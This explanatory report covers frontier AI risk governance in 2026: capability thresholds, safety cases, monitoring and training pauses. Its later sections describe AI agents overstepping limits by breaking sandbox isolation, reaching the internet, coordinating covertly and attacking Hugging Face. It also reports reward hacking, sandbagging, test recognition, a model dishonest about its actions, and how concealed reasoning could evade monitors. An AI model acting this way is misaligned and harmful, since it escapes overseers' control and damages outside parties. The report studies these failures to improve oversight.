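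The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. It can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive". That could mean red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model, an outside evaluation, or a trial with people in a laboratory. The committee weighs all the evidence and does not have to follow the scores. It then sends a recommendation to the company's leadership, which makes the final decision.

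What counts as a sign of danger depends largely on who has the burden of proof. Since October 2024, Anthropic has required staff to make an affirmative case that a model is far enough from a threshold, instead of relying on a fixed list of tests. It argued that such a list could miss new risks or trigger safeguards too early. Under this "cannot rule out" standard, the company applies the safeguards if staff can't make the case, even if nobody has shown that the model is dangerous.

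On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. The company tightened security, began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new controls.

This standard requires developers to take precautions when they are unsure whether a model is dangerous, which seems right when the possible harm is so large. But Anthropic found that its own uncertainty gave it only a weak argument for asking other companies and governments to act. The standard also becomes less selective as tests get easier for models, until a developer can't rule out danger in any new model and has to apply the same precautions to all of them. That may be acceptable if the precaution is a filter on questions about pathogens, but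 doubt alone will rarely persuade a company to halt training.

### A trial with novices in a laboratory

Researchers can test more directly whether a model helps novices by having them use it in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with language models and the internet or with the internet alone. Between June and August 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that together model reverse genetics, the method scientists use to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers registered their plan in advance.

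The main measure was how many people completed the workflow. In the group with AI models, 5.2 percent did, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet group, or about four people against five. Chance alone would often produce a gap of this size (P = 0.759). The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded compared with 55.3 percent (P = 0.059). Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned beforehand, and estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95 percent interval 0.74 to 2.62). They also found that people with AI help probably got further through the intermediate steps.

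OpenAI's definition of "meaningful counterfactual assistance" gives no number, so someone has to judge whether this result qualifies. If "meaningful" meant doubling a novice's chance of success, the best estimate would fall short, but the interval includes both a doubling and no effect at all. A developer could not use this trial to show that the models had reached the threshold, or to claim under the "cannot rule out" standard that they hadn't.

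A larger trial would narrow the interval. By a standard power calculation, a trial of this size would have had a good chance of detecting a difference only if more than 20 percent of the AI group had succeeded, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet group. A model could therefore double or even triple the number of novices who finish, and the main result might still look like chance.

The comparison also differs from OpenAI's because the participants without AI models had the internet of 2025 rather than the tools of 2021. Laboratory work is only one part of making and using a weapon, and a real attacker might be more persistent than a volunteer. Above all, the models were about half a year old when the results came out. Anthropic had the same problem with a wet-lab trial it supported. It wanted stronger evidence because its models already passed most of the quick biology tests, but more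 powerful models were available before such studies could finish.

### Four premises behind conditional rules

The argument for conditional rules depends on four premises: developers can measure the danger, they can do so in time, suitable safeguards exist, and developers will apply them.

A low score may only mean that the testers failed to draw out the model's full abilities. Anthropic's policy page (2026) includes an admission from October 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. The company thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models, and began tracking such gaps. OpenAI treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what users might later achieve.

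A model may also recognise a test and perform worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often than before. OpenAI's answer is either to find a test method that overcomes the sandbagging or to assume a cautious upper limit on the model's real ability. Setting that limit still requires someone to estimate the ability the model is hiding. For its automated research threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers consider whether AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence.

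Tests can also become too easy. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least that level. A developer can't tell from a result of "at least 16 hours" whether a model can do a month of research unaided, which is closer to what the AI research thresholds are about. Google DeepMind can partly address this problem for AI research by also looking at how much its models speed up its own work. It doesn't expect anyone else to try much harder than it does to speed up AI research this way.

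Some dangers never get a threshold because nobody can measure them well enough. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets several criteria, including that it can be measured. It has moved the risk of models copying themselves and gathering resources to a list for further research, along with the risk from nuclear weapons, which it says nobody can fully study outside a classified setting. These risks may be no smaller than those it tracks.

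Even a good measurement may come too late. Anthropic's early policy called for a safety buffer equal to a sixfold increase in effective computation between the tested level and the dangerous one. The company dropped the figure in 2024 because the science did not support confident predictions about how large the buffer should be. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds have the same weakness, because the company has to guess how far its models will advance before the next assessment. If progress speeds up, it can run automated tests more often, but not laboratory trials that last months.

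Safeguards exist for some thresholds but not for others. Anthropic found ASL-3 safeguards feasible at reasonable cost. For higher levels, it cites a RAND report stating that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Defenders of conditional rules can reply that a developer should halt precisely when a safeguard is missing. The rule is then still coherent, but it depends entirely on the developer's willingness to stop.

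Compliance is the hardest premise to defend because the same company writes the threshold, runs the test and interprets the result. It can also reword the threshold as its models get close. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic reported that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had reached its threshold for automating entry-level AI research. Two weeks later it published a complete rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped that threshold but kept one for replacing or dramatically accelerating large teams of top researchers. The rewrite also dropped Anthropic's pledge to pause unilaterally if safeguards were inadequate. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called the move from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive".

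The CB-2 threshold also changed. Under the February edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model met it by significantly helping groups such as moderately resourced teams with experts make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Since May, the model has to replace a leading specialist, which makes the threshold harder to reach, but damage comparable to COVID-19 is enough, which makes it easier. A model that greatly speeds up an expert team without replacing its top specialist could meet the old wording but not the new one. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic regards the revision as a clarification.

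Anthropic generally defends its changes by saying that it learns more about the risks as models improve, and that it publishes every change with its reasons. Some of the changes look like corrections. The February threshold for AI research, "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", could refer either to overall progress or to researchers' productivity, and Anthropic settled on overall progress after readers pointed this out. In July it added that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools merely make up for a slowdown elsewhere, so that total progress stays level. It also admitted that the idea had been hard to define. Outsiders can't always tell an honest correction from a convenient one. This would be easier if developers also judged their current models against the old wording whenever they changed a threshold.

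Competition gives developers another reason to relax the rule. OpenAI allows itself to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It must confirm that this has happened, announce the change publicly, judge that the overall risk does not meaningfully increase, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The exception has some logic, because safeguards on one model prevent less harm when an unprotected equivalent is available, but it makes the strictness of the rule depend partly on the least careful developer.

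The law partly supports the fourth premise. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to comply with the framework it publishes, so ignoring its own threshold could break the law, but the developer still chooses where to set that threshold. The conditional argument is most convincing for models that could help novices with known biological weapons, because developers have usable tests and workable safeguards for that risk. It is weakest for automated AI research, where developers are running out of usable tests and safeguards against the strongest attackers do not exist yet.

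## The written argument that a model is safe enough

When a model reaches a capability threshold, or its developer can't rule out that it has, someone must decide whether the safeguards are good enough. A developer can defend that decision in a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. Typically, the developer writes it before a major decision, such as whether to deploy a model, and an independent third party reviews it.

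Safety cases formally began in the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Aviation, carmaking, healthcare and offshore energy later adopted them. By 2014, about three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case written in Goal Structuring Notation, a kind of flow chart that shows how the claims connect. Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety frameworks.

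### What goes into a safety case

Suppose a company wants to give 1,000 of its programmers an AI coding agent for six months. The top claim of its safety case might be that this use carries an acceptably low risk that the agent will break into other people's computers. Several sub-claims support it: the agent rarely tries to bypass security controls, a monitor catches it when it does, and the network blocks whatever the monitor misses. Each sub-claim needs evidence, such as test runs or a report from hackers the company hired to attack the network.

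The company also has to state its assumptions, for example that the programmers leave the monitor on and that nobody steals the weights. Finally, it has to describe the setting, because an argument about 1,000 programmers on one network doesn't cover selling the same agent to hospitals. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that safety engineers use the term "operational design domain" for the conditions under which they vouch for a system. They also draw a boundary between the system and its surroundings, and if they draw it too tightly, they overlook risks that are their responsibility.

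*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts this procedure to AI. The developer describes everything it wants to deploy, including the software around the model and the people who review flagged outputs. It replaces "no catastrophe" with specific outcomes to prevent, such as the weights leaving the server, and justifies its assumptions about the deployment setting. It then divides the system into parts, such as one agent and its monitor, and assesses what each part could do alone before considering what they could do together.

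A test report is only one input to the argument that a model is safe enough. It might record that a model failed 40 hacking tasks, but the developer still has to explain why failing them means the model can't hack a bank. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published template for citing evidence that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack without explaining how the evidence supports that claim.

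A developer can complete every item on a checklist and still miss a danger that isn't on it. With a safety case, the developer chooses its own methods but has to show that they work for the particular system.

The developer also carries the burden of proof. A safety case extends the "cannot rule out" standard from the model's abilities to its safeguards, so a danger that nobody has tested for is a reason to refuse approval. This works only if someone has the authority to refuse and knows how much risk is too much. As an example, Clymer and colleagues suggest keeping the chance of a catastrophe during deployment below 0.1 percent, with lower limits for worse outcomes.

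### Arguments from inability, control and trust

The simplest argument is that the model can't cause the harm in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. A red team first comes up with plans for using the model to cause the harm. It then designs easier tasks that anyone able to carry out those plans could also do. If the model fails these tasks even after engineers train it on them, it presumably can't carry out the plans either. The argument's weakness is that it depends on the red team being roughly as inventive as all the model's future users and the model itself.

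In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model could do harm and claims that safeguards would prevent it. Testers check whether the safeguards would hold if the model and its users tried the best strategy available to them. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer accepts that the model could cause the harm despite the safeguards and claims that it reliably won't. Clymer and colleagues add deference, in which developers rely on the judgment of AI advisers they have already shown to be trustworthy. They expected developers to move through these arguments in this order as models became more powerful.

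The models of 2026 have made the first three arguments harder to use. OpenAI can hardly argue that Astra is unable to do serious damage by hacking when, in August, the company couldn't rule out that the model had Critical cyber capabilities. Developers can still argue inability for weaker models and for some other dangers.

Control arguments were weakened in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI concluded from the attack that it should not rely on sandboxes (isolated computing environments) alone to contain highly capable models. The company now combines them with monitoring and with network barriers that cut its training clusters off from the internet. A control argument has to cover all these layers and the ways they could fail together.

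The argument that a model can be trusted is no stronger. OpenAI says it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during training. It cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by Zvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests and wasn't always honest about what it had done.

A trustworthiness argument also depends on seeing why a model acts as it does. In November, the research group Apollo agreed to examine four claims about OpenAI's models, which Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists:

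- Training did not reward the models for subverting their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
- The models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

If the last claim is false, the third claim loses much of its support, because staff might have missed an attempt. According to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*, OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged in September that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Deferring to AI advisers would also be premature, since it would first require a convincing argument that they are trustworthy.

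For the most capable models, then, developers have to rely mainly on control arguments, supported by whatever evidence of good behaviour they can collect.

### What 300 clean test runs can prove

Suppose testers run the coding agent 300 times and never see a harmful act, which here means an attempt to get round a security control. If the agent has a chance *p* of such an act in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − p)^300. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the upper bound on *p* at 95 percent confidence:

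(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ 300 = 1 percent

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. An agent that misbehaved in 1 percent of runs would still pass this test about one time in 20.

If each of the 1,000 programmers uses the agent eight times a day for 125 working days, they will use it a million times. At a rate of 1 percent, that would produce 10,000 harmful acts. The true number might be zero, but 300 runs aren't enough for the company to know that.

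| Clean test runs | Upper bound per run | Harmful acts this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

If a single act by the model could be catastrophic and the company accepted only a 0.1 percent chance of such an act in a million uses, it would need about 3 billion test runs without one. No developer can run that many tests, so the company needs other evidence.

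One option is to test how often the monitor misses harmful acts. If testers plant 300 harmful acts and the monitor catches every one, the same formula shows that it misses at most 1 percent. The company can then argue that at most 100 of the 10,000 acts would go unnoticed. Each bound has up to a 5 percent chance of being wrong, so the company can be at least 90 percent confident that both hold. It also needs to show that someone would stop the acts in time, because an alarm raised an hour later may come too late to prevent the damage.

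The multiplication also assumes that the monitor does as well on real acts as on planted ones. An agent that conceals its reasoning might both behave well in tests and evade the monitor. The two safeguards would then fail for the same reason, and the figure of 100 would be far too low.

Confidence also declines as an argument gets longer. If an argument depends on ten independent claims and the company is 95 percent sure of each, it can be only about 60 percent sure that all ten are true (0.95^10). *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) studied a fragment of an argument about cyber misuse that had this form. It concluded that high confidence would be very hard to reach in the individual claims, especially those about future events, and even harder to reach in the complete argument. Giving several different arguments for the same claim might help, because the others could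 still support it if one failed.

The original 300 runs may also provide less evidence than they seem to. If the testers ran 30 tasks ten times each, and the agent does nearly the same thing on every repeat, they have something closer to 30 independent runs. The upper bound then rises to about 10 percent, or 100,000 acts in a million uses.

A more serious problem arises if the tests differ from real use. Suppose the agent misbehaves only when it has spent two days on a task and is about to fail, but every test lasts an hour. Testers could then see three million clean runs and learn nothing about the danger. Clymer and colleagues call this mismatch distribution shift. They use "black swans" for inputs that are too rare for testers to encounter but will turn up among millions of uses. An agent that recognises tests and behaves well only in them creates the same problem, and more tests of the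 same sort won't fix it.

OpenAI encountered this mismatch with a model it had trained for long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use revealed new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

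The company with the coding agent would therefore need to test it on tasks drawn from its programmers' actual work, including the longest ones, and try to provoke the worst behaviour. It could also give the agent to a small group first. After 100,000 real uses without a harmful act, the bound would fall to 0.003 percent, or 30 acts in the next million uses, provided that the monitor would have caught any harmful act and the later uses resemble the earlier ones. This evidence is better because it comes from real use, but collecting it exposes the company's systems to some of the risk in question.

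### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026) proposed requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI had paused such training that summer because of the Hugging Face attack and early evidence about Astra's hacking abilities, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

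OpenAI wants the documentation to eventually become a full safety case. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed.

The technical part begins with training, where reinforcement learning can reward a model for cheating, for instance by exploiting a fault in the program that grades its work. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes proposed remedies in which people and AI agents review the training data, and engineers adjust the graders to penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. Developers should also track how often a model recognises that it is in a test, and block the run if the rate passes a set limit. Automated graders shouldn't see the model's written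 reasoning, because training might otherwise teach the model to write reasoning that scores well and hides what it is doing.

For containment, the guidelines recommend using checkpoints from the run to attack the model's own sandbox and every service it could reach. Developers should store records of the agents' actions so that nobody can alter them. A live monitoring system would send urgent alerts to a person on call, and training would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an alert in time.

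Bu Shuqing explains in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an account for the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn, that the operating rules require a team member other than the case's author to write a dissent. The dissenter looks for flaws in the argument and independently estimates the risk, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the case. The company also prepares a plan for immediately pausing every affected run if someone discovers a flaw that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole.

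After a serious incident, researchers would run experiments to find the cause, such as removing one part of the training to see whether the behaviour disappears. The developer would notify affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish its findings when the investigation ends. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that developers should be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model's output, such as in another model's training data, so that they can undo its effects.

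OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them. By November 18, it reported that it had introduced safety cases and that the new requirements were slowing its releases. Zvi thought the full list was a good goal but doubted that it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He also wanted attempts at harmful behaviour to count as incidents even when a safeguard stops them. That rule would suit the statistics above, because a developer that counts only successful acts will underestimate how often its model attempts them.

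### The objection from safety engineering

Feakins, Habli and Morgan, of the University of York, come from the profession that AI researchers borrowed safety cases from. Their main complaint, published six months before OpenAI's guidelines, is that AI researchers write the safety case too late. In other industries, engineers start it when they start designing the system and update it until they retire the system. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions made throughout its development, and engineers use tests to confirm those decisions. Many AI safety cases start from a finished model and argue that it is safe because nobody has found it doing anything bad.

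Feakins and colleagues propose that the developer start by listing hazards. It would then eliminate the ones it can, reduce the rest and record what remains, and a named person would decide whether to accept that residual risk. They cite a training method that, according to OpenAI and Apollo, reduced scheming from over 10 percent to under 1 percent. Someone would still have to take responsibility for the remaining scheming. British regulators usually require risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which allows an operator to stop when further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

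Their objection is stronger now that risks emerge earlier, during development itself, as the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) also observes. OpenAI's guidelines partly meet the objection by requiring an argument before training continues. But according to The Indian Express, they don't cover internal or external deployment. Feakins and colleagues had warned against splitting the argument into separate cases for separate stages, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another.

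It is less clear that the older methods can support a case for a highly capable model. Long, a doctoral student in the same York research community, argues that anyone who tries to apply them faces unsolved scientific problems. Engineers usually vouch for a system's intended use under stated conditions. A general-purpose model has few fixed conditions, and the most worrying cases involve an adversary, who could be the user or the model itself. Feakins and colleagues concede that many of their field's quantitative methods may not transfer, and that a tiny chance of an existential catastrophe is hard to fit into an ordinary risk calculation because the severity of the harm would appear infinite.

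### An author who wants to reach yes

Engineers use the term "paper safety" for a safety document that only justifies what an organisation was going to do anyway. The developer of an AI model chooses which claims to make, runs the tests and loses money if the model is judged not safe enough. Even an honest author tends to notice evidence for the conclusion more readily than evidence against it.

Commercial pressure adds to this. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a syndicated New York Times report, describes two employees who warned executives about poor monitoring of tests months before the Hugging Face attack. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company takes such reports seriously. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports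 for 12 OpenAI launches before he quit, blames the company's culture more than any missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*.

One remedy is to have someone argue the opposite. Clymer and colleagues proposed reviewing a "risk case" alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the British Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. That history is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that a written opposing argument is useless alongside an ordinary safety case. OpenAI's dissents are similar. Their value depends on whether a colleague has enough time to work on the dissent and isn't penalized for delaying a run. Zvi would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, because OpenAI's named veto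 holders are all at a similar level of management.

Reviewers from outside the company have less reason to want the argument accepted. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes such a review of Google DeepMind's published argument that a model was unable to scheme against its developer. The reviewers found substantive new concerns that affected how far the argument applied and whether it should inform decisions. This is one review of one case, but Google DeepMind had presumably checked the argument internally before publishing it.

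Reviewers still need some standard for rejecting an argument. Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of great harm is safe. He expects reviewers to rely on unprincipled judgments and approve dangerous models under pressure from companies, even though the burden of proof, taken literally, would stop every model capable of great harm. He would rather have governments limit AI research directly while a science of risk assessment develops.

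His argument is strongest against using safety cases as the only check on development. The coding agent's safety case at least makes clear that 300 clean runs prove very little, which readers might not realize from a report that said only "no harmful acts observed". To make refusal more likely, a regulator could set the acceptable risk before it sees the case, as Clymer and colleagues recommend for the most extreme harms, and withdraw approval when new evidence contradicts one of the claims.

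## Whether to start, continue or halt training

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines call for a written safety argument before a frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The argument is useful only if someone will stop the run when the argument fails. Until 2026, halting training was mostly a hypothetical part of company policies. Between July and October of that year, OpenAI halted parts of its training several times and Anthropic halted some of its own, so we can now compare the rules with what the companies did.

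### What can go wrong before release

A thief could steal a checkpoint long before the developer finishes the model. OpenAI began encrypting Astra's checkpoints and restricting access to them while it was still developing the model, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

The model can also do damage itself. In reinforcement learning for agents, it repeatedly runs code and uses software tools, and the training program rewards it when a task succeeds. Engineers confine these attempts to isolated computers, but the actions are real. The model may also find it easier to earn the reward by attacking the surrounding system than by doing the task.

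Tests can be riskier than ordinary use because testers often switch off safeguards to find out what a model can do. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company built a test to measure how often a model tries to compromise nearby infrastructure during hacking tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions.

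Developers also face pressure to release a finished model, because they have already paid for the training and other teams have planned around the launch. A company can resist this pressure, as OpenAI did when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, but by then OpenAI had already taken the risks of training the model.

### The possible rules, from mildest to strictest

The mildest rule is to assess the risk before a training run starts. Under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tests frontier models that it plans to release, and agents for internal use if they substantially extend what AI can do. It also picks a checkpoint to test if forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk during development. Most of the July attack was carried out by a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and none of these conditions seems to clearly cover it. A forecast based on the model's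 size would also have given little warning, because it was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already in use.

A stricter rule requires tests at set points during the run, so that the developer doesn't depend entirely on the forecast.

If a test result is bad, the developer can change the training method or settle for a smaller model. After July, OpenAI expanded its use of graders that reward a model for stopping when a task is broken or impossible, and it ran smaller training experiments before resuming its largest run. This is less disruptive than stopping everything, and the small runs produce evidence, but they may not show what a large run will do. Most of the agents behind the July attack used very large amounts of reasoning, which a small trial might never have allowed.

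A rule to pause has to state what triggers the pause and who can lift it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a trigger introduced that August. When automated monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. Those teams should stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

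OpenAI also aims to issue each alert within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting the activity, so up to an hour could pass before anyone orders a stop. According to IT之家, OpenAI said in November that a new "Control Room" system can then cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds. A group of agents can do a lot in an hour. During the July attack, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but carried on after another posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline.

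The strictest rule would require a body outside the company to approve training runs. None of the laws covered so far gives a regulator a veto over the start of a run, and the EU only requires the developer to notify the Commission about a model that will pass its compute threshold. The main argument for giving an outside body a veto is that it doesn't lose money when a launch is delayed. But it would need staff who understand the run as well as the developer does. It also couldn't assess behaviour that emerges after the start, so it would have to renew its approval at checkpoints, and every slow review would leave expensive chips idle.

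### How often to test during a run

Early company policies set test intervals by the growth in computation. A developer planning a run ten times larger than its last one would test the model at 2, 4 and 8 times the old computation if it tested at each doubling. If it tested at each quadrupling, it would test only at 4 times.

If checks take place at every *r*-fold increase, the number of checks in a tenfold increase is log 10 ÷ log *r*, rounded down. Checking at every doubling gives 3.3, or three checks, and checking at every quadrupling gives 1.7, or one check.

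| Test at each | Checks during the run | Largest untested increase | Growth after the last check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling | 2x, 4x, 8x | 2-fold | 1.25-fold |
| Quadrupling | 4x | 4-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Sixfold increase | 6x | 6-fold | 1.67-fold |

The time between checks grows as training proceeds. If the run lasts 100 days at a steady pace, the doubling checks fall on days 20, 40 and 80. A dangerous ability that appears on day 45, at 4.5 times the old computation, would go unnoticed for 35 days. If the developer checked only at each quadrupling, it would not find the ability until it tested the finished model on day 100, 55 days after the ability appeared.

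Tests also take time. If the check at 4 times takes two weeks and training continues during it, the developer gets the result on day 54, when the model has reached 5.4 times. The developer has to either pause training until the result arrives or set its danger level low enough to allow for two more weeks of training.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called for tests whenever effective computation more than doubled. Effective computation counts better algorithms as extra computation. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) required tests at every fourfold increase, and at least every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning. In its first framework (2024), Google DeepMind aimed to test models after every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning.

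Judgment has mostly replaced these fixed ratios. Google DeepMind now uses its alert thresholds, and Anthropic's 2026 rewrite relies on regular Risk Reports. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework sets no fixed interval, explaining that advances in reasoning can produce new abilities with less training than before. It favours automated tests that staff can run often.

That is a good reason to stop scheduling tests by computation alone, though a developer could have kept such a schedule as a minimum. Since August 2026, OpenAI has instead required continuous monitoring of reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computation being monitored. Monitoring can catch a model misbehaving between tests, but it is less suited to finding out whether the model *could* design a weapon,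 so it doesn't replace capability tests.

### The Hugging Face incident

The problems began in May, two months before the attack, while OpenAI was training several research models with reinforcement learning. Many of the agents had no permission to communicate with each other or use the internet. On May 12, one agent left a note for others in a shared internal service, and by May 26 an agent had reached the internet. An internal team noticed some of this in late May.

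Unauthorised communication and attempts to probe the test environment became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model. Training then reinforced the probing, which OpenAI thinks may have made the model more likely to use similar methods later. Checks scheduled by the amount of computation used might not have fallen near these weeks. A rule to pause the run once the rate of such behaviour passed a set limit could have worked, if someone was measuring that rate.

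On July 4, the agents' activity knocked out the shared service. The security team opened an incident the next day, repaired the service and let cybersecurity evaluations resume. The leaders handling the incident did not realise that agents had been using the service to coordinate. The outage was probably the best opportunity to stop, because the evaluations had already been interrupted and at least one team had seen the earlier signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI's technical report describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

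Agents had re-established contact by July 8, and over the following days they broke into Hugging Face's systems. Many were stuck on a hacking evaluation with 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's security monitoring flagged unusual activity on July 19, 68 days after the first note, and staff connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

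Outside investigators then spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents did and why (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 1,200 agents had used the message board, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026) with the same title. The agents found a way to cheat on every task within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept the result. According to OpenAI's account, the scoring program never ran the check the agents were trying to defeat, so the attack did not improve their scores.

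Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the investigators covered July 7 to 13, the period OpenAI asked them to examine. The evidence about May and June, when the behaviour developed, therefore comes mainly from OpenAI. OpenAI is also the main source for the claim that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It had by then used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring of this kind of behaviour, so the comparison favours the current monitors.

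CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company blamed a failure of alignment as much as a failure of security. A pause in training therefore has to address both. Engineers can repair a network in days, but they may need longer to find out why training produced a model that attacks it. OpenAI quarantined the research model's weights and delayed its largest training runs while it worked on the two problems.

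### Astra and the pauses of 2026

OpenAI's second reason to slow down was its August 7 finding about Astra, a model that had played no part in the July attack. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI may have been the first frontier developer to commit to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns.

By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, based on evidence described in its *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100 percent on a benchmark for developing exploits from known vulnerabilities. OpenAI suspected that some of the answers had leaked into the training data, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed vulnerabilities, and Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol. While taking the new test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In trials led by experts, it also broke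 out of a hardened web browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

People often speak of "the pause", but there were several, and they covered different work.

| When | What OpenAI stopped | How the pause ended |
|---|---|---|
| From late July | Models in research clusters that could run code or use tools with internet access | OpenAI cleared the work case by case under new controls |
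| Two weeks, announced August 18 | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | It strengthened its research systems and extended monitoring |
| From August 7 | Astra work that didn't meet the stricter controls | Each piece of work could resume once it complied |
| Until August 28 | The largest planned reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra | New safety and security requirements were in place |
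| September 20 to October 1 | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Work resumed after 11 days |

The August announcements mention reinforcement learning but not pretraining. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that smaller training runs and evaluations continued. Some work can reasonably continue during a pause, because a total halt would also stop the experiments that show whether it is safe to restart. OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment work when it moved projects to its more secure systems. But a company that chooses what to pause can also keep its most valuable projects going, and outsiders have little way to check its choice.

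The September incident suggests that the conditions for restarting were too weak. On September 20, just over three weeks (23 days) after the large run resumed, a research model in training got past the network isolation and gained limited access to the internet. The repeat is discouraging because isolating these systems from the internet was one of the main purposes of the earlier pauses. But OpenAI responded far better than in May, when agents reached the internet and training continued. This time it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

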